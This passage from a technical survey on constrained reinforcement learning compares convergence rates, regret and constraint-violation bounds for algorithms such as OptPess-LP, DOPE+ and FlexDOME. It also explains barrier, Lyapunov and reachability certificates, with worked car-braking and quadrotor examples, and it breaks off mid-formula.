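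The resulting method needs about 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations. With K policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, so two policy updates reduce it to 2.75 and three to 2.375. The table lists the rates that Lu and colleagues compare, including the one that Müller and colleagues proved for fixed-length episodes. The values in the third column are calculated with every constant set to 1 and without logarithms, so they reflect only the powers of ε.

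| Method | Gradient evaluations for an error of ε | At ε = 0.01 | Coverage assumption, according to Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated dual descent (Ying, Ding and Lavaei) | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | yes |
| Regularised method (Ding and colleagues) | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² | yes |
| Optimistic method (Ding and colleagues) | log(1/ε) | about 5 | yes |
| ReLOAD | no rate | – | no |
| Regularised method (Müller and colleagues) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | no |
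| Dual descent with an inner loop (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | no |
| One policy update per price change (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ | no |

The optimistic method looks best only because the column leaves out its constants, which Lu and colleagues say may be unbounded. The coverage entry for the regularised method is also disputable, because Ding and colleagues say the method does not need an exploratory starting distribution, and their theorem assumes only a positive Slater gap.

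The 1/ε^3.5 result is for exact updates with a separate parameter for each state and action. Lu and colleagues extend it to policies built from a fixed set of features, if the features represent the action values to within order ε⁴. In both cases, the guarantee covers a policy the learner computes after training, by fixing the Lagrange multiplier at its final value and running the policy update until it converges. That policy may exceed the safety limit by an amount of order ε. The guarantee does not cover the policies the learner holds during training.

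The experiments do not test the main theoretical advance. Lu and colleagues used two grid problems, with 21 and 25 states, and started each episode in a uniformly random state, so the coverage assumption held. Of the six methods compared, theirs converged fastest, and it did not oscillate. They chose every method's settings by grid search, keeping only runs whose final violation was at most 0.001.

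The paper reports convergence to zero violation in its two-action problem, but with its regularisation weights of 0.01, the resting point is p ≈ 0.310, slightly above the limit of 0.3. The error is too small to matter in a plot, but it is the same bias that required a margin in the earlier example.

### Last-iterate guarantees from sampled episodes

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, replaced exact values with estimates from episodes. Their main setting is a linear CMDP, in which the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear functions of known features, so the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

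Their learner estimates its current policy's values by regression and adds a bonus where data are scarce. It uses these values to update the policy, then updates the multiplier with the same kind of quadratic penalty as before. It can either collect a new batch of episodes for each policy or store one more episode per update and reuse all the stored episodes.

For problems with a table of states and actions, Tran and colleagues' analysis reduces the number of episodes needed from order ε⁻¹⁴, which follows from the work of Müller and colleagues, to ε⁻⁶. Halving ε then multiplies the number of episodes by 64 instead of 16,384. Much of the improvement comes from a tighter analysis of the bias. Müller and colleagues had to let the largest permitted multiplier grow as 1/ε and shrink τ as ε². Tran and colleagues keep the largest permitted multiplier fixed and prove that the multiplier at the regularised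 solution stays below it. The violation at that solution is then exactly τ times the multiplier, as in the two-action example, where 0.05 × 0.978 = 0.049, so τ only needs to shrink in proportion to ε.

The bound is still far from practical. In a linear CMDP, the number of episodes for the version that reuses them grows with H¹⁶/(ξ⁶ε⁶), where H is the episode length and ξ the Slater gap. With H = 10, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this expression equals 10²², and it leaves out constants and the dependence on the number of features. The version with fresh batches needs on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ episodes, even if the policy class can represent every update exactly.

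The guarantee applies to the final policy. Tran and colleagues write the constraint as a minimum amount of utility, and during learning a bonus raises the estimated utility of unfamiliar actions. The bonus encourages exploration, but it also makes the learner treat these actions as safer than its data suggest, so the policies it explores with may well violate the constraint.

They tested the method on a small synthetic linear CMDP whose optimal policy they could compute exactly. Over 15,000 policy updates, the regularised learner's early oscillations died down and it then stayed nearly level, while the unregularised version kept fluctuating more. The published curves show one run for each way of collecting data, because averaging several runs would hide the oscillations. Fluctuations were also smaller with regularisation in a comparison over 30 random seeds. Both versions trained against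 the original constraint with no margin, so the test is evidence of stability, but a stable policy can still exceed the budget.

### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) avoids the multiplier's delay by not using a multiplier. The learner checks the estimated cost before each update. If the cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the learner takes an ordinary step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. The direction changes as soon as the result of the check changes, whereas a Lagrangian learner may continue to penalise cost long after its policy has become feasible.

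The reward step ignores cost, so it can cross the boundary. In the two-action example, suppose each step changes p by 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.02. Starting from p = 0.31, the learner moves to 0.36 and then 0.41. This is over the budget of 0.40 but within the tolerance, so the learner takes another reward step, to 0.46. It then takes a cost step back to 0.41, and the cycle repeats. Only the first two policies in the run stay within the budget.

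Xu and colleagues prove that the reward shortfall and the constraint error both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, so halving them takes four times as many updates. The proof does not require a feasible starting policy. The output is a policy drawn at random from those that passed the check, which in the example excludes p = 0.46 but accepts p = 0.41. This makes the output safer than a draw from all past policies, but the last policy may not have passed, and a policy that passed may still be slightly over the budget.

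### A quadrotor policy that is nearly feasible infinitely often

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) used a standard Lagrangian update to train a four-rotor drone to fly between obstacles. Their differentiable simulator computes how each policy parameter affects the flight path, so the learner does not have to estimate gradients from random trials. They trained only in simulation, where collisions do no damage.

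Their theorem states that for every tolerance ε and every update n, some later update k satisfies

C(θₖ) ≤ d + ε

The learner therefore keeps returning to near-feasibility, but the theorem does not limit the cost between returns. A run with p = 0.4 at updates 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and p = 0.8 at all others, would satisfy this condition. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim of convergence to a feasible policy.

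The proof first shows that the multiplier stays bounded. When the multiplier is large and the policy is near or over the limit, each policy update reduces cost, and the multiplier changes too slowly to rise much before the policy is feasible again. The proof then adds up the multiplier's updates, as in the argument about averages. Because the multiplier is bounded, the weighted average of the residuals must fall to zero or below, and the smallest residual cannot exceed that average. At least one policy is therefore nearly feasible, but the proof does not bound the residuals of the policies just before and after it.

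The theorem assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region and that the length of the cost gradient stays above some positive value near and beyond the boundary. It also requires both step sizes to shrink, with the multiplier's step becoming negligible compared with the policy's. Training did not follow this rule, because the multiplier's learning rate was 0.05, 100 times the policy's rate of 0.0005.

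The result is still useful for a learner trained in simulation, because the designer can measure each policy's cost and save one that is close enough to the limit. If the theorem's assumptions hold, such policies will keep appearing.

Even fully satisfying the constraint would not rule out collisions here. The cost of a time step rises smoothly as the drone approaches an obstacle, reaches about 0.97 at the surface and is never more than 2. Tan and colleagues combine the costs of all steps with a smooth approximation to the maximum, then combine the results for 256 simulated scenes in the same way. With their settings and a limit of 0.35, the constraint could hold even if eight of the 256 scenes had a cost of 1, which implies a collision, as long as the cost in the others was close to zero.

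They tested the trained policy on 10,240 simulated routes with obstacles in the way. The drone reached the goal every time, and its centre entered an obstacle on 0.44 per cent of the routes. The average cost per route was 0.571, above the training limit of 0.35, but every test route was obstructed and the flights were twice as long as in training.

| Multiplier during training | Routes with a collision | Goals reached |
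|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by the learner, ending at 2.29 | 0.44% | 100% |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.23% | 100% |
| Fixed at 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% |
| Fixed at 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% |

The policy trained with the adjusted multiplier was far safer than the one trained with a fixed multiplier of 4, even though the adjusted multiplier ended below 4. The multiplier's final value does not determine the policy, and its values earlier in training evidently affected which policy the learner found.

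The multiplier's behavior also depended on the shape of the cost. When Tan and colleagues replaced their bounded cost with one that grows without limit inside an obstacle, the multiplier kept rising throughout training, because each collision raised it sharply and a safe flight barely lowered it.

They then flew the policy on a real quadrotor without further training. Physical objects stood in for the virtual cylinders that the policy avoided. On a circuit of 12 legs among four cylinders, the drone reached all 12 goals. It flew 11 legs without a collision and intruded 8 cm into an obstacle's boundary on the other.

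## Regret proofs that count violations over the whole of training

Regret analysis adds up the errors of every policy the learner runs. This matters when the learner acts in the real world from its first episode, because a guarantee about only the last policy, or about one nearly feasible policy somewhere in the run, is then little use.

The usual setting is a CMDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and discovers them by running K episodes, with one policy πₖ in each. The average cost of a step is between 0 and 1, so the expected cost of an episode, C(π), is between 0 and H. Regret is the reward the learner has missed compared with the best feasible policy π*:

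Σₖ (R(π*) − R(πₖ))

If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

### How safe episodes hide unsafe ones

If p alternates between 0.2 and 0.6 in the two-action example, the net violation over 1,000 episodes is zero, but the strong violation, which sums only the unsafe episodes, is 500 × 0.2 = 100.

Regret has the same weakness. An infeasible policy can earn more than π*, and ordinary regret subtracts this surplus from the shortfalls, so this learner's regret is also zero. Strong regret adds up only the shortfalls, and here it is 100.

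*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* introduced OptCMDP, an algorithm whose strong violation grows only as √K. This bound rules out the alternating pattern in the long run, but individual episodes can still exceed the budget.

### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that reduces the violation to zero while keeping regret at order √K. Yu and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to combine zero violation with a regret bound that grows more slowly than K when the transitions are unknown.

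The algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy π₀ that is known to be safe. Let ξ₀ = d − C(π₀) be the spare budget of π₀. This is at most the Slater gap, because π₀ may not be the safest policy.

Before each episode, the learner averages the rewards, costs and next states it has seen for every combination of state, action and step. A combination with N visits gets a confidence radius of

β = √(Z/N),  with  Z = log(16 S² A H K / δ)

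With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within its radius of the truth for the whole run. The learner then inflates each estimated cost ĉ to

ĉ + (1 + HS) β

The 1 covers error in the estimated cost. The HS covers error in the estimated transitions, since each of the S next-state probabilities may be wrong by up to β and the rest of the episode can cost up to H.

Next, the learner calculates the inflated cost of π₀ in its estimated model. It keeps running π₀ until this inflated cost falls below the midpoint between C(π₀) and the budget. It then solves a linear programme over occupancy measures to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose inflated cost is within the budget.

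If all the confidence intervals hold, the inflated cost of a policy in the estimated model is at least its true cost, so every policy that passes the test is feasible. The learner can test policies it has never run, because it uses data from every earlier episode to estimate a single model. The failure probability δ covers all K episodes together, and Z grows only logarithmically with K.

In the two-action example, let K = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, and let π₀ always take the safe action. The learner runs π₀ for about 1,960 episodes. It then has no data on the risky action, whose inflated cost is 8.85, so the linear programme limits p to 0.023. After 10,000 observations of the risky action and 20,000 of the safe one, the limit on p has risen to 0.33. It approaches 0.4 from below as the learner collects more data.

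Pessimism can exclude the best policy from consideration and discourages the learner from trying unfamiliar actions. OptPess-LP compensates by adding a large bonus to the estimated reward:

[1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/ξ₀] β

In the example, this is 22β, eleven times the amount added to the cost. To bound the regret, Liu and colleagues mix π* with π₀, using as much of π* as the pessimistic test allows. The bonus is large enough that the optimistic reward of this mixture is at least the true reward of π*. The learner's chosen policy has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's, so its regret after the safe phase is no more than the gap between its optimistic and true rewards. That gap shrinks as 1/√N, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is at most 2√K.

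The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy exceeds the budget in any episode, and regret is at most of order

H³ √(S³AK) / ξ₀ + H⁵S³A / min(ξ₀, ξ₀²)

ignoring logarithms. The second term includes the reward lost while running π₀, which can take on the order of H⁴S³A / min(ξ₀, ξ₀²) episodes. For 20 states, five actions, five steps and a spare budget of 1, that expression equals 25 million.

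### What weakens without a safe policy

Liu and colleagues propose a Lagrangian method, OptPess-PrimalDual, for learners with no safe starting policy. The learner must know the cost of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. The method tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number.

Regret remains of order √K, and the net violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. Because the bound is on net violation, the spare budget that the margin creates in later episodes offsets the earlier excess. The run that alternates between 0.2 and 0.6 would also satisfy this bound.

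The constant is also very large. It grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes before the margin falls to half of ξ₀. That number is about 110 billion under the published formula, for a problem of the size just described with δ = 0.01.

### Reducing the pessimism

The factor HS in the inflated cost makes OptPess-LP very cautious. Bura and colleagues reduced this factor in 2022 with the DOPE algorithm, which Yu and colleagues describe and improve. DOPE uses the fact that estimates of small probabilities fluctuate less. If a next state has probability P, the error in estimating P is roughly √(P/N). The probabilities sum to 1, so these errors sum to at most √(S/N), whereas OptPess-LP allows for S/√N, and the factor S is therefore reduced to √S.

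The successor, DOPE+, reduces the factor H. An episode can cost at most H in total, so the remaining cost cannot vary by as much as H at every step. DOPE allows for that much variation, which would give a total variance of up to H³ over an episode, but Yu and colleagues prove that the variances add up to at most 2H². This replaces a coefficient of 2H in the inflated cost with 8√H, which is smaller when episodes have more than 16 steps. They also fix a flaw in DOPE, whose inflation could sometimes increase as data accumulated, even though the proof requires that it never does.

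The table compares the leading terms of the regret bounds. The last column sets all constants and logarithms to 1, so it shows how the rates compare, not which algorithm would do best on a problem this small.

| Algorithm | Leading term of regret | Multiple of √K for S = 20, A = 5, H = 5, ξ₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³ √(S³AK) / ξ₀ | 25,000 |
| DOPE | H³ √(S²AK) / ξ₀ | 5,590 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 √(S²AK) / ξ₀ | 2,500 |
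| Lower bound without constraints | H^1.5 √(SAK) | 112 |

If ξ₀ is proportional to H, the bound for DOPE+ has the same dependence on H as the lower bound, and the remaining difference is a factor of √S. Halving the spare budget ξ₀ doubles the leading term of the DOPE+ bound. The bound on the safe phase is of order H³S²A/ξ₀², or 250,000 episodes in the example, and halving ξ₀ quadruples it.

The leading term dominates the bound only in very long runs. The bound for DOPE+ also contains a term of order H⁵S³A/ξ₀², which does not depend on K. In the example, this term is 125 million, and the leading term is smaller until K reaches 2.5 billion.

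Yu and colleagues compared DOPE and DOPE+ on a three-state problem with 30 steps per episode. Over 200,000 episodes, averaged over five runs, neither algorithm violated the constraint and DOPE+ had lower regret. However, the DOPE+ runs cannot have used the constants in its theorem. One part of the theoretical inflation is at least 10⁴H²S²/N, multiplied by a squared logarithm. Even if the learner visited the same state and action in every episode, so that N = 200,000, this would add more than 100,000 to the cost of each step, while the budget for the whole episode is below 30. No policy could then pass the test, so the learner would never get beyond its safe policy.

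### A margin that shrinks during training

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) bounds the strong violation without requiring a safe starting policy. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, adds a shrinking safety margin to a Lagrangian method that uses regularisation to damp oscillations. In episode t, the step size is t^(−5/6) and the regularisation weight is t^(−1/6). The margin also shrinks as t^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor.

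Once the margin is small enough for the tightened problem to have a solution, the violation in an episode is at most the positive part of

learning error + (4H/ξ) t^(−1/6) − margin

where ξ is the Slater gap. The learning error depends on how far the current policy and multiplier are from the regularised solution. The middle term bounds the bias that regularisation causes.

In the analysis of OptPess-PrimalDual, the margins only have to offset the total error by the end of training. In FlexDOME, the margin has to cover the error in each episode, because later episodes can't offset an earlier violation when strong violation is the measure. The part of the learning error that shrinks most slowly comes from estimating the environment. It shrinks as t^(−1/6), as does the bias. Zuo and colleagues therefore make the margin shrink at the same rate, with constants and a logarithmic factor large enough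 to cover both.

The resulting strong violation is near-constant, growing no faster than a power of log T over T episodes. The margin reduces the reward in episode t by an amount of order t^(−1/6), and these losses add up to a strong regret of order T^(5/6). Over a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Other algorithms achieve √T for strong regret, but Zuo and colleagues note that those guarantees apply to averaged policies. Among methods with last-iterate guarantees, the earlier bound of Müller and colleagues is T^0.93 for both strong regret and strong violation.

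A near-constant bound can still be large. The margin has to cover the bias, so it must be at least (4H/ξ) t^(−1/6). The per-episode bound applies only after the margin has fallen to ξ/2, which takes at least 40⁶, or about four billion, episodes when H = 5 and ξ = 1. Until then, the proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode. Halving the Slater gap ξ makes this period 4,096 times as long.

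The designer also needs to know the gap ξ or a positive lower bound on it. Zuo and colleagues list the safe policy as unknown, but FlexDOME takes ξ as an input because it restricts its multiplier to the range from 0 to 4H/ξ. A large overestimate of ξ could make this range too narrow to include the multiplier needed to enforce the constraint.

A second theorem uses fixed settings instead of the shrinking schedule. The margin and the regularisation weight are proportional to a small target error ε, and the step size is proportional to ε³. According to the theorem, after on the order of ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) episodes, every policy has zero violation and a reward shortfall of order ε.

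This number appears to leave out the error from estimating the environment. If estimated values have errors of order 1/√t, the paper's lemmas give a learning error of order √ε after ε⁻⁴ episodes. A margin of order ε is too small to cover this error, and the lemmas guarantee zero violation only after about ε⁻⁶ episodes. For ε = 0.1, that is about a million episodes rather than 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

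Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, averaging over five runs. Its violation stayed close to zero in each episode, while a standard Lagrangian method and an earlier regularised one oscillated and accumulated violations. With a fixed budget, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the earlier regularised method. Removing FlexDOME's regularisation caused severe oscillations.

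These tests used the theoretical margin multiplied by 10⁻⁵ to make the algorithm less conservative. The proof needs the full margin to cover the errors, so it doesn't apply to the version tested.

### Confining violations to an estimation phase

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that, unlike FlexDOME, signals when its policies become safe. It handles problems with several rewards, such as speed and energy efficiency, and the user sets a weight for each. The algorithm measures how far each reward falls short of the best that a safe policy could achieve, then minimises a smooth version of the largest weighted shortfall.

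When the learner knows a safe policy π₀ and its cost, it chooses at random before each episode between π₀ and the policy it is learning. If the learned policy might cost as much as u > d, the probability of choosing π₀ is

(u − d) / (u − C(π₀))

This keeps the expected cost, averaged over the random choice, within the budget, so the learner can start experimenting in its first episode instead of running π₀ for a long initial phase.

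In the two-action example, an untested policy could cost up to 1, so the learner chooses π₀ with probability 0.6. Otherwise it takes each action with equal probability, at an expected cost of 0.5. The average over both cases is 0.2, which is within the budget of 0.4, but the learner has a 40 per cent chance of running a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget. Li and colleagues state that every executed policy is safe, but their proof establishes this only for the mixture, before the learner draws a policy.

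If the learner knows π₀ but not its cost, it first runs π₀ until the average cost is clearly below the budget. Li and colleagues show that this takes on the order of H²/ξ₀² episodes, ignoring logarithms. Liu and colleagues estimate on the order of 1/(Hξ₀²) episodes, but their estimate relies on an error bound that is too small. For example, if an episode costs either 0 or H depending on its starting state, the average over n episodes has a typical error of H/(2√n), which grows with H, while their bound shrinks.

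If the learner has no safe policy, it begins with an estimation phase. One procedure changes the policy to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, while another shifts the weights towards the constraints whose measured spare budget is smallest. The phase ends when the accumulated spare budget for every constraint exceeds a threshold that allows for estimation error. The learner then uses a random mixture of the policies from this phase as its safe policy.

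With high probability, all violations occur during the estimation phase, and the strong violation is at most H times the number of episodes in that phase. For n constraints, the phase lasts at most on the order of (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ξ² episodes, or about 1.25 million in the 20-state example with one constraint and a gap ξ of 1. The learner can tell when the phase is over without knowing ξ, because the stopping rule uses measured costs. After the phase ends, the safety guarantee still applies only to the mixtures.

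### From tables to neural networks

All these algorithms keep a separate count for each pair of state and action, and their bounds grow with the number of states. That works for a problem with 20 states, but a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values. A robot with such a camera would rarely see exactly the same image twice, so its confidence radii would hardly shrink, and OptPess-LP would keep running its initial safe policy.

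A neural network avoids the table by generalising, so experience in one state changes its predictions and actions in others. But the proofs rely on confidence intervals for individual table entries and provide no equivalent for a network's predictions. FlexDOME's convergence proof also assumes that the learner can adjust each state's action probabilities independently, which a network with shared weights generally cannot do. The linear CMDPs that Tran and colleagues study avoid the dependence on the number of states, but only if the environment is linear in the chosen features.

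A designer could add an estimate of a network's uncertainty to its predicted costs, as OptPess-LP does with β. Zero violation would then depend on the estimate being large enough for every policy the learner tries, including those that lead to states unlike any in its data.

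## Proofs that the system stays in a safe set of states

A car that travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If it is 8 m from a wall at that speed, it has not broken any rule, but it can no longer avoid the crash. A check that covers only the next second would miss this. After one second of full braking, the car would still be 0.5 m from the wall, but it would be moving at 5 m/s and need another 2.5 m to stop.

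For a car at distance g from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, the largest safe state set (all the states from which some policy can stay safe forever) is given by

v² / (2a) ≤ g

The set depends on the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, and a driver who starts braking 10 m from the wall hits it at about 4.5 m/s. A designer who knows only that braking lies between 4 and 6 m/s² has to plan for 4. If the true value is 5, the car keeps 2.5 m more distance than it needs. Model error therefore either breaks the guarantee or, if the designer allows for it, shrinks the region in which the learner can work.

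### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and reachability values

The proofs use a certificate, a function of the state whose behaviour over a single step rules out later violations. This avoids having to check infinitely many future steps one by one. In the table, every state must satisfy h(x) ≤ 0, and x′ is the state that follows x.

| Certificate | Condition over one step | Invariant set |
|---|---|---|
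| Control barrier function B | some action gives B(x′) ≤ (1 − k) B(x), with 0 < k ≤ 1 | B ≤ 0 |
| Lyapunov function L | the policy gives L(x′) < L(x), except at a resting point | L ≤ c |
| Reachability value F | F(x) = max( h(x), lowest F(x′) over all actions ) | F ≤ 0 |

A control barrier function B must be positive wherever h is positive, so the set B ≤ 0 contains no forbidden states. If B(x) ≤ 0 at the current state x, the barrier condition ensures that B(x′) ≤ 0 at the next state x′. By induction, a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The moving-balls update applies the same inequality to policy parameters instead of states to keep the policy within its cost budget.

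For the car, B = v²/(2a) − g works. *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires a suitable action at every state, including those outside the set. B does not meet this stricter condition, because no action can lower it once a crash is inevitable. B is still enough for the invariance proof, which uses the condition only inside the set.

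With B = −g, the condition places no limit on the action, because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later. A safety index, which Liu and Tomizuka introduced in 2014, solves this by adding a rate of change. Its simplest form for the car is −g + k₁v. To keep this from rising above zero, the car must be able to brake at v/k₁, so at 10 m/s k₁ must be at least 2 seconds. The car must then stay at least 20 m from the wall, twice the necessary distance. The nonlinear index v − √(2ag) gives exactly the largest safe set of states.

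A Lyapunov function L gives a stronger result than a barrier function. Because L falls at every step, the system stays in the set L ≤ c and also moves towards the resting point. This suits a robot that has to balance, but not a racing car that has to keep circling a track. A barrier function only limits how fast the state can approach the edge of the set, and otherwise lets it move freely inside.

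The reachability value F(x) is the largest value of the constraint function h that the system will ever encounter from state x if it acts as safely as possible. F(x) can never be lower than the lowest F(x′) among the possible next states x′, so from any state with F ≤ 0 some action leads to another such state. The states with F ≤ 0 form the largest safe set, whereas a barrier or Lyapunov function may certify only part of it.

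### Filters and known dynamics

A safety filter uses a certificate to correct the learner's actions. If the learner proposes an action u₀, the filter applies the action u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the certificate's condition. For braking b, the car's barrier changes at the rate v(1 − b/a), and the continuous-time condition is

v (1 − b/a) ≤ k (g − v²/(2a))

At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, with a = 5 m/s² and k = 0.5 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². If the learner proposes no braking, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the learner proposes 4 m/s², the filter leaves the action unchanged. At the same speed but 10 m from the wall, the filter always applies the full 5 m/s².

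The proof does not depend on the policy, so the filter keeps even a randomly initialised network safe. But the network may never learn to avoid danger on its own, and removing the filter after training removes the guarantee.

When the dynamics are known, the remaining task is to find a certificate. A computer can calculate F on a grid by repeatedly applying the equation in the table, but with 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give 10¹². For larger systems, designers usually write the certificate by hand. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) notes that the resulting constraints are often so restrictive that the learner has little room to improve.

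A filter also has to allow for the time between its decisions. At 10 m/s and 10.2 m from the wall, the car is inside the safe set, but coasting for 0.1 seconds takes it outside. A condition that applies only on the boundary is therefore enough in continuous time but not for a digital controller.

### Dynamics known up to a bounded error

If the designer can bound the model error, the certificate only has to hold for the worst case. Suppose a policy is supposed to shrink a scalar state to 0.8 of its value at each step, but the next state may differ from this prediction by up to 0.1. Then

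|x′| ≤ 0.8 |x| + 0.1

The state is certain to shrink only when |x| exceeds 0.5, but every set |x| ≤ c with c ≥ 0.5 is invariant. Halving the error would reduce the smallest certified set to |x| ≤ 0.25.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea while the learner collects data. The learner models the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar with each prediction. It starts with a safe policy and a Lyapunov function L. It finds the largest set L ≤ c in which L falls even at the unfavourable end of the error bars, gathers data there to narrow the error bars, and repeats the calculation.

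The method checks that L decreases at every point on a grid, then uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to the states in between. If the change in L varies by at most 10 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, L must fall by more than 0.1 at every grid point. Halving the spacing halves this margin but multiplies the number of grid points by 16 in four dimensions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step.

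*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) avoids the grid by forcing the policy network to be affine (a linear function plus a constant) in a buffer region just below the limit. The limit is a linear constraint y ≤ d, where y is a weighted sum of the state variables. The method treats the dynamics as a black box but assumes that, within the buffer, the rate of change of y is within ε of some affine function of state and action.

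Checking the corners of the buffer is then enough. If y falls at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner, the affine approximation gives a rate of fall of at least ε there. An affine function on a region with flat faces reaches its minimum at a corner, so the approximate rate of fall is at least ε throughout the buffer. The true rate differs by at most ε, so y cannot rise anywhere in the buffer and cannot cross the limit.

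The proof requires the action to directly affect the rate of change of y, which is true when y is a speed but not when it is the distance from a wall. It also requires deterministic dynamics and a valid ε. The policy must pass the test at every corner of the buffer, and a box-shaped buffer in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners. The proof applies only after training has produced such a policy, so it does not guarantee safety under earlier policies.

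### Expanding the safe set from inside

With better data, the learner can reduce its model error and enter states that it previously had to avoid. According to Yang, Zheng and Li, this process can continue until it reaches an equilibrium, at which data from the current safe region would no longer enlarge that region.

The model assigns to each state–action pair a set of possible next states, and it is well calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of state–action pairs in which every state satisfies h(x) ≤ 0 and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. A learner that takes only actions in the zone therefore never reaches a state with no such action left. The union of feasible zones is also a feasible zone, so there is a largest one.

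The algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two operations:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It tries every state–action pair in that zone, records the true next states, and uses them to rule out possible next states elsewhere.

The zone can grow only if data from inside it rules out some possible dynamics outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that this is necessary, so they assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous with a constant L. If L = 2, two state–action pairs that are 0.5 apart lead to next states at most 1 apart. Without an assumption of this kind, the learner could know exactly how a car brakes on dry road but learn nothing about the next patch of road, which might be ice.

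The zone never shrinks because new data only remove possible next states, so an action whose possible outcomes were all in the old zone still leads there. The algorithm must therefore stop after a finite number of rounds on a finite grid. The final zone may be smaller than the true largest safe set, because Lipschitz continuity may leave too much uncertainty about the remaining states.

To find the zone, Yang and colleagues assign each pair the value G = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until a violation if the learner acts as safely as possible and the model's uncertainty resolves as badly as possible. A pair is in the zone exactly when G = 0, meaning that N is infinite. The values satisfy

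G(x, u) = γ · max over possible x′ of ( min over u′ of G(x′, u′) )

when h(x) ≤ 0, and G = 1 otherwise. Repeatedly applying this equation converges to the correct values because each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ.

Finding every next state that Lipschitz continuity rules out is much harder. The learner would have to check whether each candidate belongs to some complete set of mutually compatible transitions. Yang and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for this, so they remove a candidate only if it conflicts with every possible next state of some other pair. This may keep candidates that could be ruled out, but it never removes the true next state if L is large enough. Even so, the worst-case running time is proportional to N³M³ for N pairs with up to M possible next states each. In one of their test problems, with 6,355 pairs and up to 13 next states each, N³M³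 is about 6 × 10¹⁴.

The method had no recorded violations in tests on three simulated problems with discrete states. The table shows what share of the true largest feasible zone the learner found.

| Task and setting | Rounds | Share of the zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass that the learner pushes), L = 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
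| Double integrator, no region with exactly known dynamics | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, L = 3 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, L = 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 95.78% |

Raising L from 1.90 to 2.00 stopped exploration almost at once. An L that is too low is worse, because it breaks the safety proof. The true constant for the double integrator is √3, or about 1.7321, so even the rounded value of 1.73 is slightly too low. From position 1 and speed 2, a push of 1 leads to the state (3, 3), while a system at rest at (0, 0) stays there without a push. These next states are 4.243 apart, but L = 1.73 allows a distance of at most 4.238. Taken literally, the rounded value would therefore rule out a true transition.

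Yang and colleagues suggest estimating L from the steepest changes in existing data, starting high and lowering it until exploration succeeds. But the estimate can be below the true value even when exploration succeeds. The tests built the initial models around the true next states, which guaranteed calibration from the start. In practice, the learner would need a valid model, deterministic dynamics and the ability to start in any state it tests.

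### Certificates learned along with the policy

Other methods start with no model and learn the certificate from experience. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) train a network to predict the reachability value of the current policy and use it as the constraint in a Lagrangian method. A second network outputs a multiplier for each state, because a single multiplier on the average cost could not enforce safety in every state.

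Such methods usually learn a discounted version of the value, which Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019:

F(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max( h(x), F(x′) )

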